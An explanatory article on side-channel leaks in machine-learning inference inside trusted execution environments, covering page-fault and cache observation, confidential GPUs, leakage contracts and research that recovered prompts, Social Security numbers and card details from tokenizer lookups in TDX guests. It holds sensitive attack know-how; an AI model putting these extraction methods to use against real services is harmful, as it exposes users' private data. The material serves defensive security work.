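# Input-dependent computation as a leak in machine learning inside trusted execution environments

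## What a trusted execution environment hides and what its host can still see

A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware isolation to run a program on a machine whose operating system and hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) cannot read the program's memory. People use TEEs to run sensitive work, commonly machine learning, on computers that belong to someone else, usually a cloud provider. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) points out that the owners of the model, the data and the machine are often different parties with different things to protect. The host, meaning the machine's operator and privileged software, runs the TEE but is not trusted with its contents.

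Suppose a program inside a TEE holds a table with four rows. A user sends a secret number from 0 to 3, and the program fetches the matching row. The host cannot read the number or the row, because the processor encrypts both. But each row has its own memory address, so a host that learns which address the program accessed also learns the number.

AES, the standard encryption algorithm, has had this problem. It uses a public 256-byte table that spans four blocks of memory on most processors. According to Intel's *Guidelines for Mitigating Timing Side Channels Against Cryptographic Implementations* (2022), an observer who sees which block a lookup touched learns 2 bits of information about a secret key, and may learn the whole key over many encryptions.

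A side channel is an indirect effect of a computation, such as its timing or the state it leaves in a cache, that carries information about its secrets. A program's access pattern is the sequence of memory addresses it reads and writes, regardless of the values stored there. A trace is everything a given observer records during one run, such as the pages touched, the sizes of transfers and when they happened.

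### What the hardware protects

Three TEEs matter most here. The oldest, Intel SGX, protects part of a single program, called an enclave. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. In all three, the processor encrypts data before sending it to memory. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues) explains that TDX gives each virtual machine its own temporary key and returns a fixed pattern to outside software that tries to read the machine's private memory. Under SEV-SNP, the processor also encrypts the contents of its registers (the few values it is working on at that moment) whenever control passes to the hypervisor. SEV-SNP also guarantees memory integrity, meaning that a virtual machine that reads its private memory gets either the value it last wrote there or an error (AMD, 2020).

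TEEs also offer remote attestation, a signed report that lets a user check which program started inside the TEE before sending it any data. The report does not show whether the program's access pattern leaks information about that data.

All messages entering or leaving a trusted execution environment must pass through memory that the host can read, so the program inside has to encrypt them itself. The host can still see their size and timing.

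### Why the host stays involved

The host needs some control over the TEE to run the machine. It decides when each virtual machine runs on the processor. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can take back control at any moment or forcibly end a guest, since otherwise one guest could make the whole computer unusable.

The host also allocates physical memory. It takes memory from one program to give to another, and when a program tries to use memory that has been taken, the host must identify what is missing to restore it. TDX limits this role by preventing the host from editing a protected machine's page tables (the records of where each piece of memory is). The host must instead send requests to a component signed by Intel. It can still request that ranges of memory be blocked and unblocked, because it needs those operations to move virtual machines and to change how their memory is divided.

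Programs inside and outside the TEE also share the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. Separate caches for every tenant would reduce speed or require more silicon, and none of the three designs provides them.

### What the host can observe

| Observation | Smallest unit it distinguishes | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Page faults | A page, usually 4 KB | Host software |
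| Cache timing | A line, 64 bytes | Host software, sometimes other programs on the same processor |
| Memory-bus traffic | A line, 64 bytes | Someone with physical access to the machine |
| Running time | Anything from a few instructions to a whole request | Host software; for whole requests, also anyone who sees when replies arrive |

Computers manage memory in pages of 4,096 bytes. If the host marks a page as unavailable, the program's next attempt to access it causes a page fault, which stops the program and passes control to the host. *Controlled-Channel Attacks* (Xu, Cui and Peinado, 2015) showed that an untrusted operating system could cause these faults deliberately to recover complete text documents and the outlines of JPEG images, each from a single run. The attacks worked against Haven and InkTag, two systems that shield an application from its own operating system. Earlier side-channel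 attacks had needed many runs to average out noise, but these had no noise because the operating system controlled the events it was recording.

The host in this setting learns only the number of the 4,096-byte page being accessed, since the hardware or hypervisor can blank out the lowest 12 bits of the address. The host therefore can't tell two functions on the same page apart from a single access. But programs usually reach them through different sequences of pages, and Xu and colleagues found that a sequence of two or three pages was usually enough to tell which function had run or which piece of data the program had read.

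Cache timing reveals memory accesses in finer detail than page-level observation, because caches hold data in 64-byte lines and a page contains 64 of them. A fetch is faster when the line is already in the cache, so an observer can time accesses to work out which lines another program has used. The measurements are often noisy because unrelated programs use the same cache. Intel mentions a method that also distinguishes 4-byte words within a line, which lets an observer learn 6 bits from the AES table instead of 2.

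The memory bus, which connects the processor to the memory chips, carries encrypted data but unencrypted addresses. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, on a machine with an SGX processor. They placed a circuit board between the memory module and its socket and used the addresses to extract confidential data from a spell checker and a database cache. An observer on the bus cannot see memory accesses served by the processor's caches. The recording itself does not disturb the program, so defences that look for suspicious interruptions do not detect it. The method requires physical access and a suitable analyser, which rented for $6,500 a month at the time.

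If one input takes longer than another, the host can tell them apart by running time, without seeing any addresses. It can also measure short stretches of a run. According to heise online's *Researchers discover vulnerabilities in Intel's Trust Domain Extensions*, researchers found that a host could count the instructions a TDX guest executes, despite a protection meant to stop it from following them one by one.

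Some AMD systems also let the host see the encrypted bytes. The host cannot decrypt them but can tell when they change. AMD warns that software is particularly vulnerable if it writes to one location when a secret bit is 0 and to another when the bit is 1.

### How coarse and fine observations combine

How much each observation reveals depends on how the data is laid out in memory. If each row of the four-row table fills a page, page faults alone reveal which row the program read. If the rows are 64 bytes each and share a page, page faults show only that the program read the table, but cache timing can show which row. If the rows are 16 bytes each, the whole table can fit in one cache line, in which case neither observation distinguishes the rows.

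A host can combine page faults with cache inspection. It can use page faults to detect reliably when the program reaches a point of interest, then inspect the cache at that moment, before other activity overwrites the evidence. Hornetz and colleagues did this on TDX.

In *Leaky Cauldron on the Dark Land*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2017) combined measurements in other ways on real SGX hardware. Cache measurements alone located a memory access to within 16 KB, and measurements of the memory chips alone to within 1 KB at best, but the two together located it to within 64 bytes. They also tracked pages without causing faults by reading a flag that the processor sets when a program uses a page, and used timing to fill the gaps. Recovering one signature key this way interrupted the enclave about 1,300 times, compared with 71,000 times using page faults.

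These results undercut two proposed defences for SGX. One was to put all sensitive code and data on a single page, which fails if the observer can see accesses to individual cache lines. The other was to watch for an abnormal number of interruptions, but the program can generate 1,300 interruptions in normal use. It is safer to assume that the host sees every cache line the program touches, in order, and the time of each access.

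### Who is supposed to close these channels

TEE makers generally leave side-channel defenses to software developers. Wang and colleagues recorded Intel's early position that SGX did not defend against observation of power, cache misses, branch timing or page accesses, and that software vendors should design their enclaves accordingly. In its description of SEV-SNP, AMD likewise leaves it to developers to write sensitive code that resists cache side channels.

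The position has changed little since. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a notice responding to Hornetz and colleagues, describes observing shared caches and timing as "architecturally permitted" and says that software inside the TEE can mitigate the attack. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026), a bulletin on the same work, classes such techniques as known and out of scope for SEV-SNP. The hardware has improved slightly. AMD's *SNPeek* (2026) lists Zen 5 processor features that hide encrypted bytes and restrict the host's view of performance counters. Neither feature hides which cache lines a program touches.

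External reviews can have the same gap. Google's assessment of TDX 1.5 excluded attacks that leak memory access patterns, so it provides no evidence about whether a workload leaks information through those patterns.

### Data-oblivious programs

Software can keep the trace from revealing secrets. A program is data-oblivious if its trace depends only on information declared public, so changing a secret value does not change the trace.

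Let pub(x) be the public facts about an input x, such as its length, and let T(x) be the trace the program produces on x. T(x) is a random variable because the program may use random numbers. The program is oblivious if, for any two inputs x and x′ with pub(x) = pub(x′), the observer cannot distinguish T(x) from T(x′).

*OLIVE* (Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2022) quantifies how well an observer can distinguish inputs by their traces. Its definition treats only the input's length as public and requires that, for any two inputs of the same length, the statistical distance between their distributions of traces is at most δ. This distance ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when a single trace is always enough to tell the inputs apart. An observer who must guess which of two equally likely inputs produced a trace will be right with probability at most (1 + δ)/2. *OLIVE* calls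 an algorithm fully oblivious when δ is negligible in the cryptographic sense.

The direct lookup in the four-row table has δ = 1 against an observer who can tell the rows apart. The program could instead read all four rows every time, in the same order, and keep only the one it needs. This gives δ = 0 for the access pattern but takes four reads instead of one.

A claim of obliviousness covers only the trace it is defined over. Kato and colleagues define theirs over memory accesses, which leaves out timing. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) assumes an adversary who sees both pages and cache lines of a TDX guest, and requires that branches, loop bounds and memory indices do not depend on secrets. It excludes timing attacks and does not claim that the compiled program as a whole is oblivious.

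### Replacing a branch with a conditional move

Lookups and branches are the two sources of leaks. The branch example below, adapted from Intel's guidelines, adds one to a counter unless the counter has reached a limit, in which case it stores an error code. The secret here is whether the counter has reached the limit.

```
# With a branch
if state >= limit:
    state = error
else:
    state = state + 1

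# With a conditional move
next  = state + 1
flag  = (state >= limit)
state = conditional_move(flag, error, next)
```

In the first version, the processor runs different instructions, at different addresses, depending on the comparison. The difference may show up in running time or in the cache, and it also shows up in page faults if the two paths lie on different pages.

The second version has only one path. The processor always computes `state + 1` and makes the comparison, then executes a conditional move (CMOV on Intel and AMD processors), which either copies the error code over the result or leaves the result alone. This happens in registers, which the host cannot read. In either case, the processor then writes once to the same address. Intel states that CMOV takes the same time whatever its arguments are on all x86 processors current in 2022, and that when one of the values comes from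 memory, the processor always loads it before testing the condition. The trace is therefore the same for both outcomes.

The same source code can compile to either a branch or a conditional move. Intel compiled one C function twice and got a branch without optimization and a conditional move with it. But AMD (2026) suggests turning optimization off for critical code, because an optimizer can remove protections the programmer added. Since optimization can add or remove protection, someone has to inspect the compiled program, and do so again after any change of compiler or settings.

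Conditional moves also add work, because the program must compute both alternatives and discard one. This hardly matters for a single addition, but where a branch would have skipped a large block of computation, the program must now run the whole block every time.

### Where a language model's trace can vary

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number. It uses each number to fetch a vector from an embedding table. This is the same kind of lookup as the four-row example, but the table has many thousands of rows. A vector of 1,024 four-byte numbers occupies 4,096 bytes, the size of a page.

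The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, which mostly multiply them by large matrices of weights. An ordinary dense multiplication reads every weight in a fixed order, so its access pattern depends on the sizes involved and not on the text. It does depend on the text when a model saves work by using only some of the weights for a given token or by stopping before the last layer.

The model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt together. During decoding, it produces the answer, normally one token at a time, and uses each new token to compute the next. A host that counted the decoding steps would know roughly how long the answer was, even if every step had an identical trace.

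## Deciding which facts about a run may be visible

A leakage contract is a written list of the facts about a run that observers may learn. Everything else is secret. A program is data-oblivious if any two inputs with the same public facts produce matching traces, so the list is needed to decide whether a program qualifies.

It is best to list the public facts before changing any code, since each secret takes work to hide. For example, the program can stop as soon as the model finishes if the length of a reply is public, but otherwise it has to continue with dummy work so that short and long replies look alike. The list also helps with testing, because a tester who finds that the trace varies can check whether it varies only with those facts.

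Two programs called "oblivious" can hide different things, because published defences differ in which facts they treat as public. In *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning*, Umar, Marathe and colleagues (2025) protect table lookups inside Intel SGX but let observers learn the model's architecture, how often requests arrive and how many categorical features (such as a user's city or age group) each request uses. Kato and colleagues make only the input's length public.

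A language model needs a slightly wider definition than a table lookup, because the length of its reply depends on the weights and random choices as well as the input. Let r be a run, consisting of the input, the weights and the tokens the model generated. Let L(r) be the public facts about the run and T(r) its trace. The program satisfies the contract if, for any two runs r and r′ with L(r) = L(r′), the observer cannot distinguish T(r) from T(r′).

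### Three secrets and three observers

A chat service has to protect the user's messages, the model's replies and the model's weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design document by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a system in which the user, the model's owner and the cloud provider each treat the other two as possible attackers.

The same document calls for keeping the model's architecture confidential. This conflicts with Umar and colleagues' contract. It is also hard to achieve, because even a perfectly regular computation reveals the number and size of the model's layers. To hide its architecture, a service would have to add dummy layers or enlarge the real ones. Making the architecture public and keeping only the weights secret takes much less computation.

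Besides the host, two other observers matter. A co-tenant is another customer's program on the same machine, with no special privileges. A network observer sees the encrypted messages between the user and the service.

| Secret | Host | Co-tenant | Network observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | Pages and cache lines touched, sizes of transfers | Cache lines, if it shares a cache | Size and time of the request |
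| Output | The same, plus the number and timing of decoding steps | How long generation lasts | Size and timing of each part of the reply |
| Weights | Sizes of layers, any weights the program skips | Little beyond general activity | Total response time |

The host can usually do whatever a co-tenant or a network observer can. It can run its own program next to the TEE, and the service's messages pass through its network equipment. A defence that works against the host will therefore usually work against the other two. Separate columns are still useful because some services restrict the host by other means and then only need to defend against the other two.

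*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, lists side-channel resistance as a security goal separate from the confidentiality of inputs and models. It includes leakage during token-by-token generation among the field's open problems.

### Which operations have a fixed trace

The next step is to check whether each of the model's operations has the same trace for every text of a given shape. The shape consists of the number of tokens, the number of requests processed together and the dimensions of the model.

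| Operation | Same trace for a given shape? | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | No | Dictionary entries and branches |
| Embedding lookup | No | The row read, which identifies the token |
| Dense matrix product | Yes | Nothing |
| Attention | Yes, if it covers every position | Positions read, if it skips some |
| Expert routing | No | Which experts' weights the model reads |
| Sampling | Depends on the code | Sorting steps, cut-off point |
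| Key-value cache | Depends on the server | Reuse and removal of stored entries |
| Batching | Yes, at a fixed batch size | Batch size, when requests come and go |

**Dense matrix products.** These make up most of the computation. A dense layer takes a vector x and computes

y_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j

for each output i. The program steps through every i and j in a fixed order. The address of the weight W_ij depends only on i, j and the width of the matrix, and the values themselves only enter into multiplications and additions inside registers. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights needs 16,777,216 multiplications per token, whatever the token is.

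This argument fails if the software skips multiplications by zero or uses branches to implement the activation functions between dense layers. Some processors also take longer to process certain floating-point values, such as extremely small ones. Umar and colleagues exclude that problem from their analysis.

**Attention** compares the current token with the earlier ones. At step t of a reply to a prompt of n tokens, ordinary attention reads about n + t stored positions, so its trace reveals the length but not the words. Some models save time by attending only to positions that seem relevant, and which positions those are depends on the text.

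**Tokenizer and embedding lookup.** Umar and colleagues assume that the tokenizer runs on the user's own device, which is often practical because many tokenizers are public. A service that runs the tokenizer on the server has to include it in the contract. The embedding lookup exposes the reply as well as the prompt, since the model looks up each token it generates in order to produce the next one. Many models also use the embedding table in the last layer to score every possible next token, but this reveals nothing because it reads the whole table.

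In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, so the weights the model reads depend on the token.

The model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the sampling code uses these to pick a token. A common method sorts the tokens by probability and keeps only the most likely ones, up to a total probability such as 90%. The number it keeps depends on how certain the model is. Code that examines every token in a fixed order avoids revealing this number but does more work.

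Attention uses certain vectors from earlier tokens at every step, so the server stores them in a key-value cache. Many servers also reuse these vectors when a new request begins with the same text as an old one. The new request then finishes sooner, and its sender can infer from this that someone else recently used the same opening.

Servers process requests in batches and often let new ones join as others finish. A host that sees the batch shrink from eight requests to seven learns that one reply has just ended.

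Umar and colleagues studied recommendation models and one language model, GPT-2, on ordinary processors. They conclude that lookups are the main difficulty, and that the other layers are either already secure or can be protected with almost no overhead. This conclusion does not apply to mixture-of-experts models, because GPT-2 has no experts.

### What changes with a confidential GPU

Most large models run on GPUs, which have their own memory and connect to the main processor over PCIe, a link that the host can watch. The H100 was NVIDIA's first GPU with a confidential mode, which works with a confidential virtual machine such as one under TDX or SEV-SNP. Software in the virtual machine encrypts data and places it in a staging buffer that the host can read. The GPU then copies the data and decrypts it inside a protected region of its own memory.

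This encryption hides the content of a transfer but barely changes its size. If a program sends the GPU a prompt as four-byte token numbers, 300 tokens take 1,200 bytes. If the program then fetches each new token as soon as the model chooses it, the number of small transfers back gives the length of the reply.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examines these transfers on an H100 attached to an SEV-SNP virtual machine and identifies six kinds of path between processor and GPU. On the path that carries the driver's commands, the driver encrypts each command and the GPU's control processor encrypts its replies, but the headers around both stay readable. When a command fills more than one slot in the queue, an observer can infer its type with high accuracy from the number of slots alone.

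Gu and colleagues also timed 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the GPU's control processor over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so an observer who can time the transfers could tell large ones from small ones. They call this a potential channel but did not recover any user data through it. They recommend making such transfers take constant time or adding random delays.

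These are the driver's own transfers, and they don't carry prompts or weights. Prompts and weights go through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. The relevant parts of CUDA are closed source, and Gu and colleagues list the security of that path as unknown.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports bulk transfer speeds on the newer B200 under TDX. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and measured performance, not security. Their figures imply that a 4 KB transfer takes about 32 microseconds and a 64 KB transfer about 35, so the two are hard to tell apart by timing alone. A 1 MB transfer takes about 0.15 milliseconds and a 64 MB transfer about 7 milliseconds, so the duration of a large transfer gives a good estimate of its size, even to someone who cannot inspect the staging buffer.

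Replaying GPU operations as a recorded "graph", which they recommend for speed, may also help with leakage. A program can launch each operation separately, or it can record a whole decoding step as a graph and replay it. In their synthetic test, a step involved about 181 launches, and confidential mode made it 2.41 times slower with separate launches but 1.04 times slower with a graph. A replayed graph runs the same operations in the same order each time, as a fixed trace requires, although the memory addresses used within an operation can still depend on the data.

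The GPU's memory is also harder for the host to observe than the processor's. Confidential mode blocks the host from the protected region, and Gu and colleagues note that known cache attacks on NVIDIA GPUs typically assume an attacker with direct access to the same GPU. Moving the embedding table to the GPU may therefore remove the host's easiest way to see lookups. This benefit disappears if the table is too large for the GPU's memory and the program has to fetch rows from main memory on demand.

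### Performance counters in confidential mode

Performance counters record events such as cache misses, and profiling tools use them to show in detail what a GPU is doing. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's confidential mode deliberately disables kernel profiling (a kernel is a GPU program) and restricts CUDA's fine-grained event timers to prevent timing side channels. The GPU's global clock still works, but Asad and Grunseid had to turn on the GPU's debug mode to time individual kernel launches, and a production service should keep that mode off. Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise want accelerators to disable debugging and measurement while they handle confidential data.

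Those restrictions apply to software inside the virtual machine. From the host, Gu and colleagues read the 16 MB address range that exposes the H100's control registers. The share of fields that returned a value fell from 7.94% in normal mode to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, in confidential mode. NVIDIA does not document what they all contain, so a cautious contract should allow for the possibility that some of them reflect the workload.

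### A timing channel between separate GPUs

Disabling counters does not stop an observer who only needs a clock. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two customers who each have their own GPU in the same server, where the GPUs share main memory. One customer, the observer, repeatedly times reads of its own memory, and those reads slow down when the other customer's GPU writes to many different pages.

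The slowdown appears to come from address translation. Each page that a GPU writes to needs an entry in a translation table, and the hardware often fetches that entry from main memory, which adds traffic. The signal disappeared when the researchers turned translation off and returned when they turned it back on.

Some language models are too large for their GPU and keep part of their data in main memory. Such a model writes to main memory for as long as it generates text, so the length of the resulting slowdown indicates the length of the reply. On five models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the observer's estimates of reply length had a rank correlation with the true lengths of 0.95 to 0.998 (where 1 is perfect) when the researchers set the lengths, and 0.71 to 0.80 when the models ended their replies on their own.

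The observer could also sometimes tell whether the model had refused a request, because some models give short refusals. Balanced accuracy (0.5 for guessing) reached 0.955 on the smallest model. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it was 0.65 and 0.82 in two attempts, and a third attempt failed. The method did not work on Mistral-7B, which mostly answered the forbidden requests at full length.

The channel has several limits:

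- Song and colleagues obtained all of these results on ordinary shared servers, not in confidential mode.
- About a third of attempts on new runs failed because the observer could not tell where one reply ended and the next began.
- Requests had to come one at a time, with gaps of about two seconds or more.
- The memory system had to be busy already, or the observer had to create the load.
- A common production setup, the vLLM server with the LMCache storage layer, did not leak in any of four configurations. It writes to main memory in short bursts.

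Encryption would not remove this kind of contention, since encrypted writes also occupy the memory system. But confidential mode might weaken the signal. The signal depends on how many different pages the GPU writes to, and a staging buffer that the driver keeps reusing covers few pages.

Song and colleagues tested two defences. The first placed the customers on separate memory controllers, which reduced the slowdown from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. The second made the program write to the same amount of memory whatever it was doing. With that amount set at 256 MiB, an observer who had retrained on the defended program did no better than chance. The researchers did not measure how much either defence slows a real service.

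### What operators have published about side channels

As the previous section explained, Intel and AMD leave most side-channel defence to the software inside the TEE, whereas Pattern Labs and Anthropic include it in the isolation that the cloud provider's hardware supplies. They also list side-channel attacks among "systemic" risks, which come with the underlying technology and some of which a service may treat as out of scope. Their remedy for systemic risks is to watch for newly disclosed flaws and install patches. That works for hardware bugs, but Intel will not patch cache observation that it regards as permitted by the architecture, so the leak remains if the service leaves the problem to the chip maker.

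Google commissioned the security firm NCC Group to audit Private AI Compute, its cloud service for AI features on phones. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) spent 100 person-days on the audit and reported in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that the service does not pad messages, so an observer can work out the length of both request and response. They considered this leak minor by itself but recommended padding for especially sensitive uses. They also noted that the timing of requests can be revealing, for example when a phone sends a summary request each time an email or call arrives.

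The audit also covered a relay that hides users' network addresses. Anderson and colleagues found that timing might identify users under certain conditions, and rated this hard to exploit. Google replied that noise from many simultaneous users makes it difficult to match requests to people. This argument is reasonable for a single request at a busy time, but weaker when an observer can follow someone over many requests, because the noise averages out. The audit excluded the SEV-SNP platform, so it provides no evidence about memory access patterns.

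Apple has the most ambitious position. In 2026 it extended Private Cloud Compute, its system for running AI requests from Apple devices, to Google's data centres, using TDX and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the company does not rely solely on confidential computing to stop attacks by privileged software, including side-channel attacks. Apple also holds that it must verify and publish the host's firmware and operating system and block administrators from accessing them. According to Converge Digest, Apple ranks confidential inference systems by level, and only the highest level includes defences against sophisticated side-channel attacks.

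This approach limits who can observe the program's trace but does not change the trace itself. If the host runs only approved software, nobody should be able to record page faults or cache timing. The protection depends on that software having no exploitable flaws, and it does not hide the size and timing of network messages. Apple was still adding protections during a preview in summer 2026, and InfoQ (2026) reported that an updated security guide would follow later in the year.

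### An example contract for a chat service

Suppose a service runs a chat model on a confidential virtual machine and GPU and does not trust the host. Its contract could look like this.

| Fact | Status | What the program must do |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and software version | Public | Nothing |
| Time of each request | Public | Nothing |
| Padded prompt length | Public | Round every prompt up to a set size |
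| Padded reply length | Public | Continue with dummy tokens up to a set size |
| Batch size | Public | Fill empty places with dummy requests |
| Words of the prompt and reply | Secret | Hide lookups and use fixed-order sampling |
| True lengths | Secret | Use padded lengths in every loop and transfer |
| Experts chosen | Secret | Hide the routing, or use a model without experts |
| Whether the model refused | Secret | Give refusals the same padded length as answers |
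| Reuse of another user's stored text | Secret | Turn off sharing between users |
| Weights | Secret | Never skip work because a weight is zero |

Suppose a service pads prompts to 512 tokens and replies to 256. One request is a 300-token question about a medical symptom, which the model refuses in 40 tokens. Another is a 480-token request for a recipe, which it answers in 230. Both runs have the same public facts, so the host must not be able to tell them apart. The first run has to generate 216 dummy tokens after the refusal, and attention has to read the padded positions as well as the real ones.

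The contract also has to be consistent, because an observer can combine public facts to work out secret ones. If the service adds a smaller reply size of 64 tokens to save money, the refusal falls into the smaller size and the recipe into the larger one. The public length then largely reveals whether the service refused, which the contract lists as secret. The service must either pay for longer refusals or move refusals to the public part of the list and tell its users.

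Whether the time of each request may be visible also depends on how the model is used. In a chat window, it reveals only that someone is using the service. If the same model summarizes every incoming email, it reveals when the user receives mail, and the service may have to send dummy requests on a fixed schedule to hide this.

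## How tokenizers and embedding tables reveal text and user data

A table lookup leaks more directly than any other operation in a model, because the secret value determines the address. As in the four-row example, an observer who knows the table's layout can turn the address back into the entry's number. Larger tables can reveal more. A lookup in the 256-byte AES table, which spans four cache lines, reveals 2 bits to an observer who sees which line the program touched, while a lookup in a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens can reveal up to 17 bits.

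Other leaks take more interpretation. Umar and colleagues compare image-recognition models, where the activation functions can leak. An observer has to build a statistical model of how access patterns relate to images, and can then only guess the kind of image.

A chat service looks up the same secret text in three places. The tokenizer looks up pieces of the prompt in its vocabulary to get their numbers. The model uses each number to fetch a vector from the embedding table. A detokenizer turns the numbers in the reply back into text. Protecting only one of these lookups achieves little if the host can watch the others.

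### How a tokenizer's search exposes the text

Tokenizers commonly keep their vocabulary in a hash map. A hash function turns a piece of text into a bucket number, and each bucket has a short list of entries. The program compares the text with each entry in turn until it finds a match or the list ends.

In an example from Hornetz and colleagues, "Hello" belongs to bucket 2,813, which lists "PAINT", "Hello" and "USTR" in that order. A search for "Hello" accesses the entry for "PAINT", then the entry for "Hello", and stops. A host that sees only those two addresses accessed can tell that the text was "Hello".

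Sometimes the cache lines that a search touches cover two entries. In the same example, the host cannot tell from the last access alone whether the program was looking up "Hello" or "fection". But the hash function is public, so the host can work out that "fection" belongs to bucket 1,712. The search began with "PAINT", which is in bucket 2,813, so the program must have been looking up "Hello".

Many current models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly joins neighbours into longer pieces. A merge table sets which pairs can join and their order of priority. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what this exposes with the text " BPE", which begins with a space. The tokenizer looks up the four characters and then checks three pairs: the space with B, B with P, and P with E. These lookups do not show which pair it joined, but on the next pass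 it looks up pairs that contain " B" as a single piece, so it must have joined the space and the B. Because the procedure is deterministic, an observer who replays it from the memory addresses arrives at the same tokens.

Some tokenizers place their entries according to a random seed set when the program starts. This only delays the host, because the layout stays the same until the program restarts. A host that can send its own prompts can learn which address goes with which entry.

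Running the model on a GPU does not protect the tokenizer either, because tokenization normally happens on the CPU before the GPU receives anything. Lee and colleagues tried moving the tokenizer to the GPU, where the host could not see its accesses, but it ran 632 times slower because GPUs handle this kind of branching code badly.

Keeping the weights secret does not help either, because the host needs only the vocabulary, and a company that fine-tunes a public model usually keeps that model's vocabulary. The method as described would not work against a model with a private vocabulary built from scratch, but Hornetz and colleagues consider such models rare.

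### Recovering prompts from a TDX guest

Hornetz and colleagues tested all this inside a TEE and presented the results at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. They ran llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, in a TDX guest with a single virtual processor and 8 GB of memory. Tokenization and inference ran on the main processor. Acting as the host, they combined page faults with cache inspection to record which vocabulary entries the guest accessed.

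The researchers drew 500 one-sentence questions at random from a public question-answering dataset to use as prompts. The guest processed each question once, so the researchers could not average out errors over several runs.

The raw record contains more than the prompt because the tokenizer, while splitting the text, looks up many fragments that it does not use in the final split. For the prompt "Please reverse 'dlroW olleH'", these include "rev", "lease" and "leas". When a fragment is not in the vocabulary, the search runs to the end of a list and the host wrongly records the last entry. But one stretch of the record spells out the prompt in order. The researchers gave each record to a language model, GPT-5 nano, and told it to pick out the prompt.

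They scored the result by

similarity = 1 − d(P, P′) / max(|P|, |P′|)

where P is the true prompt, P′ is the recovered one, |P| is the number of characters in P, and d is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. A score of 100% means an exact match.

| | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 128,256 | 262,144 |
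| Average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Exact recoveries, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Similarity below 50%, out of 500 | 26 | 14 |
| Average tokenization time while observed | 62 ms | 346 ms |

The attack recovered more than half of the questions exactly, and most of the others with only a few wrong characters or words. The delay is too short for most users to notice.

In the first test, GPT-5 nano may have repaired damaged records by guessing, since ordinary questions are fairly predictable and a language model can often fill in a missing word. The researchers' second test avoided this problem by using no language model to clean up the records. They generated 500 fictitious customer profiles, each with a name, home address, email address, US Social Security number and credit card details, and counted an item as recovered only if it appeared in the raw record character for character.

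The Social Security number appeared in 90.8% of cases with Llama 3.2 and 99.8% with Gemma 3. The complete card details (number, expiry date and security code) appeared in 79.2% and 93.6% of cases, respectively. Home addresses were correct less often, because a longer item is more likely to contain at least one error. Many of these errors were trivial, such as "Ave/" for "Ave.". Nobody can guess a random card number from context, so the digits must have come from the trace.

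### How far the TDX result extends

Before the host can read any prompts, it has to find which memory pages hold the guest's vocabulary. Llama 3.2's vocabulary filled 2,175 pages. The researchers mapped them in about six hours by sending roughly 4,000 prompts of their own, and the guest ran about ten times slower than usual while they did so. The mapping was almost perfectly accurate, and the recovery figures above apply only once it has succeeded.

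The host has to repeat this work whenever the program restarts, so a service could restart its tokenizer every few hours. This is weak protection, because Hornetz and colleagues describe a way to map many entries at once that they estimate would need only about 120 prompts.

The single virtual processor probably matters more, because it made the guest perform one search at a time, and the host could easily tell where each began and ended. A busy service tokenizes several users' prompts at once on different cores. The lookups are the same, but the host also has to work out which accesses belong to which prompt. The experiment does not measure how often the host would succeed.

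The researchers wrote the small server program that accepted the prompts. They recovered prompts on only one processor model, but the page and cache signals appeared on all three generations of Intel server processor they tried. They notified Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025 but did not test any of those companies' services.

Anyone who runs llama.cpp or a similar server in a TDX guest should assume that a malicious host can read the prompts. One remedy is an oblivious tokenizer, which makes all lookups look alike but is somewhat slower. Another is to run the tokenizer on the user's device, as Umar and colleagues assume.

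### Replies

Turning a reply back into text is simpler than tokenizing a prompt, because the detokenizer uses the token's number directly as a position in an array and has no list to search. In llama.cpp, each array entry takes up 40 bytes, so a 64-byte cache line holds parts of two or three entries. Hornetz and colleagues calculate that the host could still identify the exact token under ideal conditions, because some entries cross the boundary between two lines, but they did not test this.

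*Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) recovered replies this way, but on ordinary shared hardware rather than in a TEE. The observer was an unprivileged program that shared a physical processor core with the model on a laptop or desktop. It could also send the model its own prompts, which it used to learn the cache activity each token produced.

This observer sees much less than a TEE's host. It cannot cause page faults in the other program, and many tokens look the same to it. Weiss and colleagues therefore sorted tokens into groups with similar cache activity and trained a language model to turn a sequence of groups into text. If a group contains both "doctor" and "window", the surrounding words usually show which is right.

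The recovered text kept the meaning of the replies in tests on general conversation, medical questions and programming. The method also worked against OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. The method applies to both llama.cpp and HuggingFace's tokenizer library, which many other programs rely on.

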